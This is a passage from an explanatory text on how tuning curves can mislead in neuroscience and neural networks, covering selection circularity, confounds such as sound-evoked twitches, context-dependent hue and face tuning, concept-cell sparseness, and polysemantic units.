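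A unit counted as number-selective if a two-way ANOVA showed that its response differed between numbers (p < 0.01), with no significant effect of image set and no significant interaction between number and set. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer before the classifier, 3,601 (9.6%) qualified. Their tuning curves peaked at a preferred number, fell off gradually on either side and closely resembled those of neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number can arise as a by-product of learning to see.

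The method behind these curves was circular, because the same 336 images were used to choose the units, set their preferred numbers and draw the plots. The monkey neurons were selected in a similar way, which could account for some of the resemblance. But chance alone would have led to the selection of only about 1% of all the units tested, or 376. Independent noise would also have produced curves that were flat away from the peak, whereas these curves sloped there. So most of the 3,601 selected units probably did respond to something related to number.

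The evidence is much weaker for some larger numbers than for small ones. More than three quarters of the selective units preferred 1, 2, 4 or 6, but only 19 to 25 units preferred each of 18, 20, 22 and 24. If 376 false positives were spread evenly over the sixteen numbers, each number would get about 23, so the curves for 18, 20, 22 and 24 could be entirely noise.

Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to classify, from the selected units' responses, whether two images had the same number of dots. Its accuracy on new images was 81%, against 50% for guessing. Because the test used new images, this result isn't circular, and it shows that the units as a group carry information about number. It doesn't show that each unit is a detector for its preferred number, or that the original network uses the information.

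Other researchers soon found number-tuned units in untrained networks. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and still found units tuned to number. In the full study, Kim and colleagues (2021) argued that number tuning needs no visual experience. Researchers have since found other kinds of tuned units in untrained networks.

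Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result. They gave the network of Nasr and colleagues random weights, ran the same test and found that 12.8% of the units were number-selective, more than in the trained network. In their view this discredited the test, which used 336 images to judge more than 37,000 units. When they repeated the test on the trained network with more images, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2% at 20 images per combination and to zero at 80. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly.

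Zhang and Wu were right that the original result was fragile, but having too few images relative to units doesn't explain it well. Each unit is tested separately, so about 1% of pure noise units should pass however many images there are, yet the share that passed fell from 9.6% to zero. The more likely cause is the requirement that a unit show no significant effect of the image set. With seven images per combination, the ANOVA misses small effects of dot size or layout, so units with those effects count as pure number units. With 80 images, it detects the effects and the units fail. If so, the units did respond to number, or to something close to it, but hardly any responded to number alone.

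A second experiment by Zhang and Wu supports this reading. They trained the same kind of network to name the number of dots, and about 60% of its units still passed the test at 100 images per combination. When they made the dots vary 50% more in size than in training, no units passed at 100 images, but the network still named the right number 64.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among sixteen answers. A network can therefore hold much information about number even if none of its units meets the definition. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers made a related objection, that a network could have a sense of number without number-selective units, and suggested training a simple linear classifier on the whole layer instead.

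Later studies have mostly examined groups of units rather than single units. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* found that groups of units in a trained AlexNet encoded the number of objects in realistic scenes, and that this depended on training. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) asked what happens to a network's original number units when it learns about number. They taught a network modelled on the visual system, already trained on objects, to name the number of dots from 1 to 9, and it reached 99.6% accuracy.

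Of the units in its top layer that had been number-selective before this training, 80% lost their selectivity, 17% switched to another number and 2.9% kept the same one. Only about 15% of the units that stayed selective therefore kept their preferred number, and chance would give 11%, since there were nine numbers. The original preferences may have been mostly noise, but learning could also have overwritten real ones. When Mistry and colleagues disconnected the few persistent units from the output, accuracy did not fall, and when they left only those units connected, accuracy was 25%. After training, most units in the top layer responded both to number and to the type of image, so the strict definition would not have counted them as number-selective, even though the network was nearly perfect at the task.

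Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet. Using the same ANOVA, uncorrected for the number of units, they found that 7.7% of units were number-selective in the untrained network and 5.7% in the trained one. A linear classifier could tell which of two images had more dots with 84.5% accuracy using the untrained network and 85.4% using the trained one.

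The networks differed on a harder task, which was to pick the image with the larger proportion of white dots when the other image had more white dots in total. The untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained one scored 60.6%. So the network with more number-selective units was worse at separating number from proportion. The score on these conflicting pairs can also be misleading. A network trained only on images of random noise scored 72.5% on them but 52.3% on pairs where number and proportion agreed, so it was probably not judging proportion well.

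Chance therefore doesn't fully explain the number-selective units in these networks, but neither their count nor their tuning curves are good evidence that a network has number detectors.

### Controls

The most general safeguard is to split the data first, then choose the units and their preferred stimuli on one part and measure the tuning on the other. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend putting odd-numbered runs in one part and even-numbered runs in the other, because noise can be correlated across trials within a run. Cross-validation uses the data more fully, since each part serves as the test set in turn, but the researcher has to repeat the selection of units from scratch each time.

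Researchers can sometimes avoid splitting the data by selecting units on a criterion unrelated to the result, such as a cell's location. Selecting units by their total response to stimuli A and B can bias a test of which stimulus they prefer, even though the total weights both equally. If B has fewer trials, its average is noisier, and the selection will favour units in which noise happened to raise the average for B.

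Correcting for multiple tests limits how many noise units pass. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of units. For 10,000 units, a threshold of 0.01 becomes 0.000001, and the chance that any noise unit passes is at most 1%. The Bonferroni correction can reject many weakly tuned units, so researchers often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. Neither correction makes the height of a selected peak accurate, so researchers still need separate data to measure it.

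Using more stimuli gives real tuning a better chance of passing a strict threshold. It also shrinks the noise bump, whose average height is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. With sixteen numbers and 21 images of each, the bump in a noise unit averages 0.39 times the standard deviation of the unit's response to a single image. With 240 images of each, it averages 0.11 times that standard deviation. A non-significant result from a small sample is poor evidence that a unit ignores something, such as dot size. The researcher should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then estimate how large the effect could be.

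For an artificial network, the replication has to use new stimuli, because repeating the original images will usually reproduce the curve exactly, including any chance effects of which images were chosen. New dot patterns are very easy to generate. Labels for units in language models also need to be tested on new passages, because the passages used to come up with a label can't also confirm it.

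## Tuning to a variable that only accompanies the real one

In the apple example, a unit that responded only to colour had a tuning curve for ripeness, because most of the ripe apples were red. Real experiments contain confounds that are much harder to spot.

### How a confound produces a curve

Suppose a unit responds only to z, with an average response g(z), and an experimenter plots its activity against s instead. The measured curve is

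f(s) = E[g(z) | s]

The tuning curve for s is flat only if the average of g(z) is the same at every value of s. Zero correlation between s and z does not guarantee this. A mouse might run at the same average speed in light and in darkness, but steadily in the light and in short bursts in the dark. A unit that fires only at high speeds would then seem to prefer darkness.

Suppose s and z each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the unit's response is r = 5 + 2z. When s rises by 1, z rises by 0.6 on average, so the response rises by 1.2 on average. The unit therefore has a sloping tuning curve for s, even though s has no effect on its response. Regressing r on s and z together gives the correct slopes, 0 for s and 2 for z.

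The correction depends on measuring z well. Suppose the experimenter has only a noisy version of z, with independent noise of variance σ². The slope for s in the joint regression is then

slope for s = 2ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between s and z. If the noise has the same variance as z itself, this comes to 1.2/1.64, or about 0.73.

| Predictors in the regression | Slope for s | Slope for z |
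|---|---|---|
| s alone | 1.2 | – |
| s and z | 0 | 2 |
| s and z with noise of variance 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.73 |
| s and z with noise of variance 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The noisy measurement accounts for only part of z's effect on the unit. Since s also carries information about z, the regression attributes some of the rest to s. More trials make the estimate of 0.73 more precise but don't bring it closer to zero, so the false tuning becomes more statistically significant. An experimenter who reports controlling for a badly measured confound may have removed less than half of its effect.

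### Sounds in the visual cortex

Several groups had found that neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice respond to sounds, and they attributed this to direct connections from the auditory cortex. In *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex*, Bimbard, Sit and colleagues (2023) tested another explanation, that sounds make mice move and that the movement, or the change of internal state behind it, affects V1.

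Researchers recorded from 640 V1 neurons in eight mice while playing short film clips of animals. They paired each of 12 soundtracks with each of 12 videos (one soundtrack was silent and one video blank) and presented every combination four times, so averaging over the videos isolated the effect of the sound. A decoder identified the soundtrack from V1 activity on a single trial 18% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, so by the usual standards these neurons carried information about sound.

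The sounds also made the mice twitch, mostly in the whiskers. The twitches differed from sound to sound but were similar across trials and even across mice. A decoder that used only video of the mouse identified the soundtrack 16% of the time, which was not detectably worse than a decoder that used V1 activity. The movements had a similar time course to the V1 activity (a correlation of 0.75) and came about 28 milliseconds before it.

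Bimbard and colleagues then compared three models of the V1 response. One used only the identity of the sound, another used only the mouse's movements, eye position and pupil size, and the third used all of these. The behavioural model predicted new trials better than the sound model, and adding the sounds did not significantly improve its predictions. Even if the response depended only on behaviour, errors in measuring the movements should have allowed the sounds to improve the predictions, as in the regression above. The lack of improvement is therefore stronger evidence against tuning to sound than it may look.

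The mice didn't move identically every time they heard a sound, and V1 activity followed these differences between trials. If each sound had always produced the same movement, a behavioural model could have predicted V1 activity even if that activity were a genuine auditory response. V1 activity also correlated with movement when no stimulus was present, though more weakly (0.29). In three further mice, Bimbard and colleagues cut fibres running from auditory to visual cortex on one side of the brain. They estimated that this left that side with less than a third of the auditory input that the other side received, yet the response to sounds was equally large on both sides.

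*Triple dissociation of visual, auditory and motor processing* (2024) partly disagrees, reporting an early response to sound in V1 that starts after about 27 milliseconds and does come from the auditory cortex. Activity related to face movements starts later, at about 80 to 100 milliseconds. Bimbard and colleagues may have missed the early response because they averaged activity in 30-millisecond bins, smoothed it further, and recorded mostly from the middle and deep layers of the cortex. But the 2024 study also found that the movements explained the neurons' tuning to sound frequency. So V1 probably receives some auditory input, but a V1 neuron's tuning curve for pitch may mostly describe how much the mouse twitches at each pitch.

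The problem arises even with simple stimuli. Zimmer-Harwood, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Auditory Cortex Distinguishes between Spontaneous and Sound-Evoked Movements*, found that pure tones make mice move their whiskers. Tones at 80 decibels did so reliably in the frequency range mice hear best, and the effect was measurable at volumes as low as 50 decibels. A mouse's whisker movements therefore also have a frequency tuning curve.

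Playing the sounds in random order doesn't remove this confound, because the sounds themselves cause the twitches. In a sense the V1 activity does depend on the sound, but by way of the mouse's reaction to it, so it is a mistake to conclude that V1 is processing what the mouse hears. Bimbard and colleagues caution that the twitches may not cause the V1 activity directly. A sudden change in arousal could produce both, which would help explain why other researchers have seen responses to sound in anaesthetised mice that could not move.

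### Place, direction and muscles

When an animal moves freely, the experimenter doesn't choose the stimuli. A rat exploring a box doesn't face every direction in every place. *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum* describes this uneven sampling as unavoidable, and often worst at the walls, which a rat can approach only from certain directions. As a result, a place cell, which fires when the rat is in a particular part of the box, can seem tuned to head direction.

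Imagine a place cell that fires at 10 spikes per second in an area beside the east wall and 1 spike per second elsewhere, whichever way the rat is facing. The rat spends 20% of its east-facing time in that area, but only 5% of its west-facing time. The cell's average rate is 2.8 spikes per second when the rat faces east and 1.45 when it faces west, so a plot of firing rate against head direction shows a clear preference for east.

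A common correction, which *Directional Tuning of Phase Precession Properties in the Hippocampus* uses, assumes that the firing rate is the product of a place factor and a direction factor:

rate(x, d) = p(x) q(d)

The method searches for the two curves that together make the observed spikes most likely. Starting from a guess at p, it calculates how many spikes place alone would produce in each direction, and sets q(d) to the observed number divided by this expected number. It then updates p in the same way, using q, and repeats both steps until the curves stop changing. In the example, place alone predicts the observed rates of 2.8 spikes per second facing east and 1.45 facing west, so q is 1 in both directions and the false tuning disappears.

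*Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus* applied this kind of correction to cells in part of the rat's thalamus. The place cells kept their preferred places but lost most of their apparent information about direction. Many head-direction cells, which fire when the head points a particular way, showed the opposite pattern, losing most of their information about place. The result was less clear for head-direction cells that fire in time with the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation of roughly 4 to 12 cycles per second. Of these 158 cells, 20 also met the criteria for place cells, but each fired over more than a fifth of the arena, so they fit that category only loosely.

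The correction can't describe a cell that prefers north in one corner and south in another, because the model allows only one direction curve for the whole box. It also has to extrapolate to any combination of place and direction that the rat never visited, and there can be many of these near the walls.

In the motor cortex, the confound comes from the geometry of the arm. Many neurons there fire most when the hand moves in one particular direction, and their firing falls off roughly as a cosine of the angle away from that direction. Researchers have often taken this to mean that the neurons encode the direction of hand movement. Mussa-Ivaldi pointed out in 1988 that neurons related to muscles could produce the same curves, and Todorov developed a related argument in 2000.

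The mathematics is short. A muscle's length L depends on the position (x, y) of the hand, so when the hand moves at speed v in direction θ, the length changes at the rate

dL/dt = (∂L/∂x) v cos θ + (∂L/∂y) v sin θ = |∇L| v cos(θ − θ₀)

Suppose a muscle lengthens by 0.3 cm for each centimetre that the hand moves to the right, and by 0.4 cm for each centimetre that it moves forward. If the hand moves at speed v in direction θ, measured from rightward towards forward, the muscle's length changes at a rate of 0.5v cos(θ − 53°). A neuron that follows only this muscle will have a perfect cosine tuning curve for hand direction, with a preferred direction of 53°.

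An experimenter can test whether a neuron follows muscle length or only hand direction by having the animal make the same hand movements with its arm in a different posture. Changing the posture changes how muscle length depends on hand position, so the neuron's preferred direction should shift if it follows muscle length and stay the same if it follows only hand direction. A shift would not prove that the neuron follows muscle length, because posture also changes the forces on the muscles and the angles of the joints.

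### Neurons that follow choices

The dispute over action-value neurons had a second part, which has nothing to do with drift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that never calculates the value of an action. It stores a single number, W, and chooses action 1 with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−W)). After each trial it updates W:

W(t+1) = W(t) + 0.17 × (2R − 1)(a − P)

Here R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2. The learner becomes more likely to repeat its last choice after a reward and less likely to repeat it otherwise. This simple rule was enough for the learner to master all four blocks of the task, in 228 trials on average.

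Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then analysed the learner as an experimenter would analyse a real animal, by fitting the standard action-value model to its choices. This gave them estimates of Q₁ and Q₂, although the learner had no such quantities. They also simulated "policy neurons", whose firing depended only on P. The standard analysis classified 38% of these as action-value neurons, compared with the 9.5% expected by chance.

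The probability of choosing action 1 depends on how much better it has been than action 2, so a policy neuron correlates positively with Q₁ and negatively with Q₂. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients is significant. The simulated spike counts were noisy, and each coefficient reached significance in only about a third of the neurons. In most of the policy neurons mislabelled as action-value neurons, the second correlation was presumably present, but the test did not detect it.

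Many researchers had tried to rule out such neurons by adding the animal's choice on each trial to the regression. In the simulation, this reduced the share of false labels only from 38% to 36%. The neuron in the worked example helps explain why, because it follows the probability of a choice, and a single choice is a very noisy measurement of that probability. If an animal picks an action 70% of the time, each trial still shows only whether it picked that action. Excluding every neuron that correlated significantly with choice left 24% with the false label.

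Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's solution uses the sum and the difference of the two values. The task has four pairs of reward probabilities:

| Probabilities for actions 1 and 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each sum occurs once with each difference, so the two are uncorrelated if the pairs come up equally often. A policy neuron should vary only with the difference, a neuron that tracks the overall level of reward only with the sum, and an action-value neuron with both. In simulations with the pairs in random order, 32% of the true action-value neurons and 5% of the policy neurons showed significant effects of both. A researcher would therefore need to find clearly more than 5% of neurons passing this test before concluding that any were action-value neurons.

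The test works only once learning has settled, and only if the two sets of probabilities have the same variance. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also accept that no analysis can rule out every alternative. For example, a neuron that follows Q₁ − ½Q₂ correlates with both the sum and the difference, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as an action-value neuron. Other neurons might follow the ratio of the two values.

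### Dot number in artificial networks

An experimenter has complete control over the input to an artificial network, but some features still can't vary separately. The number units that Nasr and colleagues found in an image network illustrate the problem. If an image contains n dots, each with area a, their total area is na, so changing the number of dots must also change the area of each dot, the total area, or both. Doubling the number doubles the total area if the dots stay the same size, and halves the area of each dot if the total area stays the same.

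Suppose a unit responds most when dots cover 40 pixels in total. It will seem tuned to the number four if each dot covers 10 pixels, and to eight if each covers 5. A unit tuned to number itself would peak at the same number in both sets. Nasr and colleagues checked for such differences, but they probably used too few images to detect units that respond to a mixture of number and the properties that accompany it.

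### Controls

The most direct control is to present every value of the feature with every value of the suspected confound, which breaks the correlation between them. This works even if the experimenter doesn't know how the unit responds to the confound, because the average of g(z) is then the same at every s. Bimbard and colleagues did this for sounds and videos, and the four pairs of reward probabilities do it for the sum and the difference. Experimenters can't do this for a twitch that the stimulus causes or for the areas of dots, and it's difficult in a freely moving animal.

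The usual alternative is an encoding model, which predicts a unit's activity from several variables at once and which the researcher checks on held-out data. Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, applied one to 794 neurons from 14 mice looking for food in an open box. The medial entorhinal cortex is closely connected to the hippocampus, and researchers had sorted its neurons into types by the shapes of their tuning curves. The model was

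rate = exp(w_position + w_direction + w_speed + w_theta)

where each w is a weight that the model learns for the current value of that variable. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the place-and-direction correction is in effect a small encoding model of the same kind. For each neuron, Hardcastle and colleagues looked for the best model with one variable, then added others only if they significantly improved the prediction of held-out data.

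The model mostly detected more tuning than the older method, which scored the shapes of tuning curves. It classified 71% of the neurons as encoding position, head direction or running speed, compared with 42% by the older method, and 37% as encoding more than one of these variables, compared with 7%. About 80% of the head-direction cells encoded more than one variable, so the name "head-direction cell" was incomplete rather than wrong. The model left out 49 of the 332 neurons that had passed the older test, and the tuning of those 49 tended to be less stable over the session.

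Held-out data protect against overfitting but not against a confound, because position, direction and speed are correlated in the same way in both parts of the recording. In the worked example, the noisy measurement of z explains 50% of the variance in the response. Adding s raises this to 61%, and the improvement would appear in held-out data too. Someone fitting an encoding model would conclude that the unit encodes both. If the noise variance were above about 1.8, s would predict the response better than the measured z, and s would be selected in a search for the best single variable. A similar error can occur if the model assumes the wrong shape for the response to z. Some of the mixed tuning in the entorhinal cortex could have arisen in these ways, although the held-out tests can't measure how much.

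Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, take a different approach. Their method tests every neuron against every behavioural variable using mutual information, then tries to decide which of the resulting labels are redundant. They applied it to recordings from the hippocampus in 16 mice, with 17 variables that included position, speed, head direction and contact with objects. Counting each neuron once per session, 1,480 seemed to respond to two or more variables. For each pair of labels on a neuron, the method uses the first of these rules that applies:

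1. If one variable is part of the other or nearly duplicates it, a fixed list decides which to keep. Running takes priority over speed, for example, and body direction over head direction.
2. If the neuron seems tuned to both position and a zone, such as a corner, the two become a single label. This is the zone if the neuron's preferred place lies there, and position if not.
3. If the two behavioural variables are unrelated, both labels stay.
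4. Otherwise, the method calculates how much information each variable gives about the neuron once the other is known. If the two variables overlap, it generally drops one that keeps less than 10% of its original information.

The rules reduced the number of neurons with several labels by 41%, from 1,480 to 868. Most of this reduction came from the first two rules. Only 260 pairs of labels reached the fourth rule, and both labels were kept in 92.7% of those. The 41% therefore depends partly on convention. The researchers defined running as moving faster than 5 cm per second, and their rules kept only the running label for a neuron that qualified for both running and speed. That sensibly avoids counting one response twice, but it doesn't establish which variable drives the neuron.

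The fourth rule can also keep a false label when researchers measure the confound badly. In the worked example, if the measurement of z has noise of variance 1, s gives 0.32 bits of information about the response by itself and 0.18 bits once the noisy z is known. It keeps 56% of its information, which is above the 10% threshold, so the false label would remain. To estimate how often such errors happen, Pospelov and colleagues used the real behaviour of the mice to simulate neurons that each followed one variable. After all four rules, 4.5% of the simulated neurons still had several labels, compared with 11.2% of the selective neurons in the real data, so some of the remaining mixed tuning is probably real. However, the method compares variables only two at a time and can miss links that unfold over several seconds, such as the link between the direction a mouse is facing and the place it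 reaches soon afterwards. If objects never move, the method also can't properly separate a response to an object from a response to its location.

Encoding models and INTENSE can adjust only for variables that someone has measured. Before Bimbard and colleagues, some studies of sound responses in V1 had checked for eye movements or licking, but may have overlooked small twitches of the whiskers and snout. Using the activity of other neurons as predictors can help with a confound that nobody has identified, since an influence such as arousal will affect many of them. If ten other units each carry z plus independent noise of variance 1, the noise in their average has variance 0.1, and using that average as a predictor reduces the false slope in the worked example from 0.73 to 0.16.

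Stevenson, London and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Connectivity and Tuning Curves in Populations of Simultaneously Recorded Neurons*, tried this on ten recordings from six brain areas, each with 31 to 107 neurons. When they added the other neurons to the model, the difference between the top and bottom of the tuning curves shrank by 34% to 82% on average, depending on the recording. The neurons' preferred stimuli changed much less. In most of the cortical recordings, the activity of 10 to 30 other neurons predicted a neuron's spikes better than its tuning curve did. To check that these results weren't just due to neurons sharing the same tuning, the researchers simulated neurons that had the recorded tuning curves but were otherwise independent. Adding other simulated neurons to the model reduced the variance that tuning explained by at most about a tenth.

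A drop of 34% to 82% does not measure how much of the tuning is spurious, because real tuning can also shrink when a neuron's inputs are added to the model. Stevenson and colleagues describe a toy network in which neuron 1 responds to a stimulus and drives neurons 2 and 3. Adding neuron 1 to the model removes all the tuning of the other two. Almost every neuron beyond the sense organs gets its tuning from other neurons in this way. If researchers could record all the inputs to an orientation-tuned cell in V1 and add them to the model, its tuning to orientation would disappear too, even though it is real. In actual recordings, most of a neuron's inputs are missing, and an apparent link between two neurons may come from a third that nobody recorded. A large drop is therefore a reason to look for an unmeasured influence such as movement or arousal, but the researcher still has to find out what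 it is.

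## Tuning that holds only for the stimuli tested

A unit can depend on a feature, with noise and confounds ruled out, and still respond to that feature differently outside the experiment. To draw a tuning curve for hue, an experimenter usually varies the hue and keeps everything else constant, for example by always showing the same shape on the same background. If z stands for these other properties and z₀ for the values the experimenter chose, the measured curve is

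f(s, z₀) = E[r | s, z = z₀]

Someone who then calls the unit "tuned to orange" probably means more than this, perhaps that it prefers orange at other values of z too, or on average across the scenes an animal normally sees. The measurement doesn't establish either claim.

### How context changes the preferred stimulus

Here is an invented unit that responds to both hue and texture, with its firing rate in spikes per second.

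| Hue | Plain surface | Leafy texture |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 20 | 4 |
| Green | 6 | 16 |

On plain surfaces the unit prefers orange, and on leafy ones it prefers green. If 90% of the surfaces the animal sees in each hue are leafy, the average response is 5.6 to orange and 15 to green. Hue and texture are uncorrelated, so texture is not a confound, and the preference for orange on a plain screen is a real effect of hue. But the unit's overall preference depends on the mix of textures, because on average it prefers orange if more than about 46% of surfaces are plain, and green otherwise.

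The preferred stimulus stays the same if z only stretches the curve or moves it up and down:

f(s, z) = a(z) g(s) + b(z), with a(z) > 0

Averaging over any mix of z that doesn't depend on s then gives g(s) times a positive constant, plus another constant, so the peak doesn't move. Contrast affects orientation tuning in V1 roughly this way. Experimenters can't assume that every property behaves like contrast, and they can't test every combination. With 16 hues and ten values for each of four other features, there are 160,000 combinations. Showing each once, at one every 0.3 seconds, would take more than 13 hours.

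### Hue tuning in area V4

Ari Benjamin's overview *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* describes getting around this problem by estimating a second tuning curve from responses to natural scenes and comparing it with the laboratory one. Benjamin and colleagues tried this in V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway that researchers first described as a colour area.

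Researchers recorded from 90 neurons in one monkey and 80 in another. When they filled the screen with one hue at a time, 79 neurons in the first monkey and 17 in the second had reliable hue tuning. The monkeys also looked at 551 photographs. The first monkey could look around freely, and they treated each of its nearly 78,000 fixations as a separate stimulus.

The curves from the plain screens could not predict the responses to photographs. For all but one neuron, the predictions were worse than guessing the neuron's mean rate every time. A confound could have caused this failure, because green in a photograph often appears with the texture of plants. The researchers therefore estimated hue tuning from the photographs in two ways.

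The first was a regression model that predicted a neuron's firing from the amounts of 16 hues in its receptive field. They then used it to predict the neuron's firing for a patch of a single hue. Across neurons, the preferred hues from this method had a correlation of −0.02 with those from the plain screens. However, the model ignored shape and texture, and it had to extrapolate because photographs seldom contain patches of just one hue.

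The second method avoided both problems. The researchers ran each photograph through an image classifier and trained a model to predict the neuron's response from one of the classifier's late layers, which carries information about shape and texture as well as colour. They then removed some of the colour from all the pixels in one range of hues and measured how much the predicted response changed. Repeating this for eight ranges gave a tuning curve. They had first shown the model plain coloured images, but this failed to recover the known tuning of simulated neurons, probably because the model had been trained only on photographs. Removing a little colour at a time kept the images close to the original photographs and did recover the tuning.

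The new curves also had little in common with those from the plain screens. Noise can't explain the mismatch, because curves from two separate halves of the photograph data agreed much better. However, the evidence comes mainly from one monkey, whose attention may have affected its responses as it looked around. Measuring tuning with coloured shapes instead of plain screens, as most earlier studies of V4 did, might help it carry over but seems unlikely to solve the problem, because hue and shape interacted significantly in 44 of 60 neurons when other researchers varied them together. Some tuning curves do generalise, such as those for orientation in V1, which are similar for gratings and natural images.

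Mixing features in this way may be useful to the brain. A neuron that responded to only one rare feature would be silent most of the time. If each neuron responds to k features, about k times as many neurons can help represent any one scene, and each can fire at a lower rate. In the standard model of spiking, the variance of a spike count equals its mean, so lower rates mean less noise. This argument assumes that noise is independent across neurons, but it gives a reason to expect context-dependent tuning outside V4 as well.

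### What face cells respond to

The monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of the visual pathway, contains clusters of "face cells", which respond more to faces than to other objects. Researchers have studied them almost entirely with pictures of faces. Issa (2012) tested one cluster with several sets of images and found that a single eye within the outline of a face drove nearly all of its face cells. An eye in the wrong place in the outline drove them nearly as well as a complete face.

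Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, recorded the responses of face cells to hundreds of objects. Differences in a cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Features from artificial networks trained to recognise objects in general accounted for this relationship, but colour and simple shape didn't. The researchers concluded that a face cell's tuning is best understood as a direction in a general space of object features, with faces lying far along it.

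Illusory faces, such as the face people see in an electrical socket, help test whether a cell responds to a face or to its parts. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight monkeys 100 pictures of objects with illusory faces and 100 pictures of similar objects without them. Recording sites that preferred real faces also tended to prefer illusory ones. That preference alone would suggest that the cells detect faces, but human ratings of how face-like each picture was explained only about 0 to 2% of the variation in these sites' responses. When the researchers cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, people found it much harder to see a face, but the cells' preference remained. It came mainly from the quarters with the "eyes", which are only object parts on their own.

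More recent work complicates the idea that face cells have one general tuning. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each picture by 60 numbers derived from AlexNet and modelled each cell's response as

r = c · f

where f is the list of 60 numbers and c is the direction in which the response rises fastest. They estimated c twice for each cell, once from its responses to objects and once from its responses to faces. If the cell had a single tuning, the two directions should have agreed. Across 151 cells in one face area, the weights on the first two dimensions had correlations of just 0.16 and −0.07, and the direction from faces explained none of the variation in responses to objects. The same analysis did find agreement in AlexNet's own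 units, which have a single direction by construction.

Shi and colleagues divided the responses into 20-millisecond windows and found that the directions for faces and objects agreed between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The direction for faces then changed, reversing along the main dimensions in 62% of cells, while the direction for objects stayed the same. Averaging over the whole response had mixed two different tunings to faces. With enough cells, the later activity was better for telling individual faces apart.

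Vinken and colleagues' account therefore seems right about how face cells distinguish faces from other objects, but their responses to objects are a poor guide to how the cells later distinguish one face from another. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues that researchers should stop defining tuning strictly as a fixed response to certain stimuli. In the same article, Johannes Fahrenfort is less sure that the switch marks a change from detecting faces to identifying them, and suggests it could reflect a change in conscious experience.

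### How many concepts a concept cell has

Some people with epilepsy have electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, to guide their treatment. Recordings from these patients revealed what Cao (2025) calls identity neurons, which respond to many different pictures of one person. The most famous responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* adds that it did not respond when she stood next to Brad Pitt, but did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

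A patient can look at only about a hundred pictures in a session, so a neuron that responds to one of them may also respond to many things the researchers didn't show. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated how many in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006). They defined sparseness, a, as the fraction of the things a person knows that activate a given neuron. They first treated every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update those probabilities based on the number of pictures that produced a response in each session.

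With a strict response threshold, data from 1,425 units in 11 patients gave a mean estimate of 0.54% for the share of objects a neuron responds to. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different objects, so each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

If such a neuron responds to any of the pictures in a session, it will usually respond to just one. The average session had 88 pictures. If a is 0.54%, the chance that a neuron responds to none of them is 0.9946⁸⁸, or 62%, and the chance that it responds to exactly one is 30%. So of the neurons that respond to at least one picture, about 78% will respond to only one, even though each has dozens of other effective stimuli that the patient never saw.

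The estimate assumes that all the neurons are equally selective, and the data don't fit that assumption very well. The model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the researchers found about 8, which between them responded to 16 pictures. The responsive units were therefore less selective than the model implies, and some of the unresponsive ones may have served a different function. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9%.

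Other biases would mean that the true figure is lower. Electrodes tend to miss neurons that hardly ever fire, and the researchers chose pictures the patients knew well, which may produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues also considered whether these neurons signal how recent or familiar something is. In that case, each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time. The figure of 50 to 150 is therefore very rough, but a response to one picture in a hundred is still weak evidence that a neuron stands for one concept.

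### Polysemantic units and the BERT illusion

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. The Aniston neuron may not qualify, since Aniston and Kudrow are closely connected, but many units in artificial networks do. One likely reason is that a network has more features to represent than it has units. It can give each feature its own direction in the layer's activity, so that every unit takes part in representing many features. This causes little confusion as long as few of the features occur together. In a simple version, the activity of one unit is

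r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_m z_m

where each z is the strength of one feature in the input and each w is the unit's weight for it.

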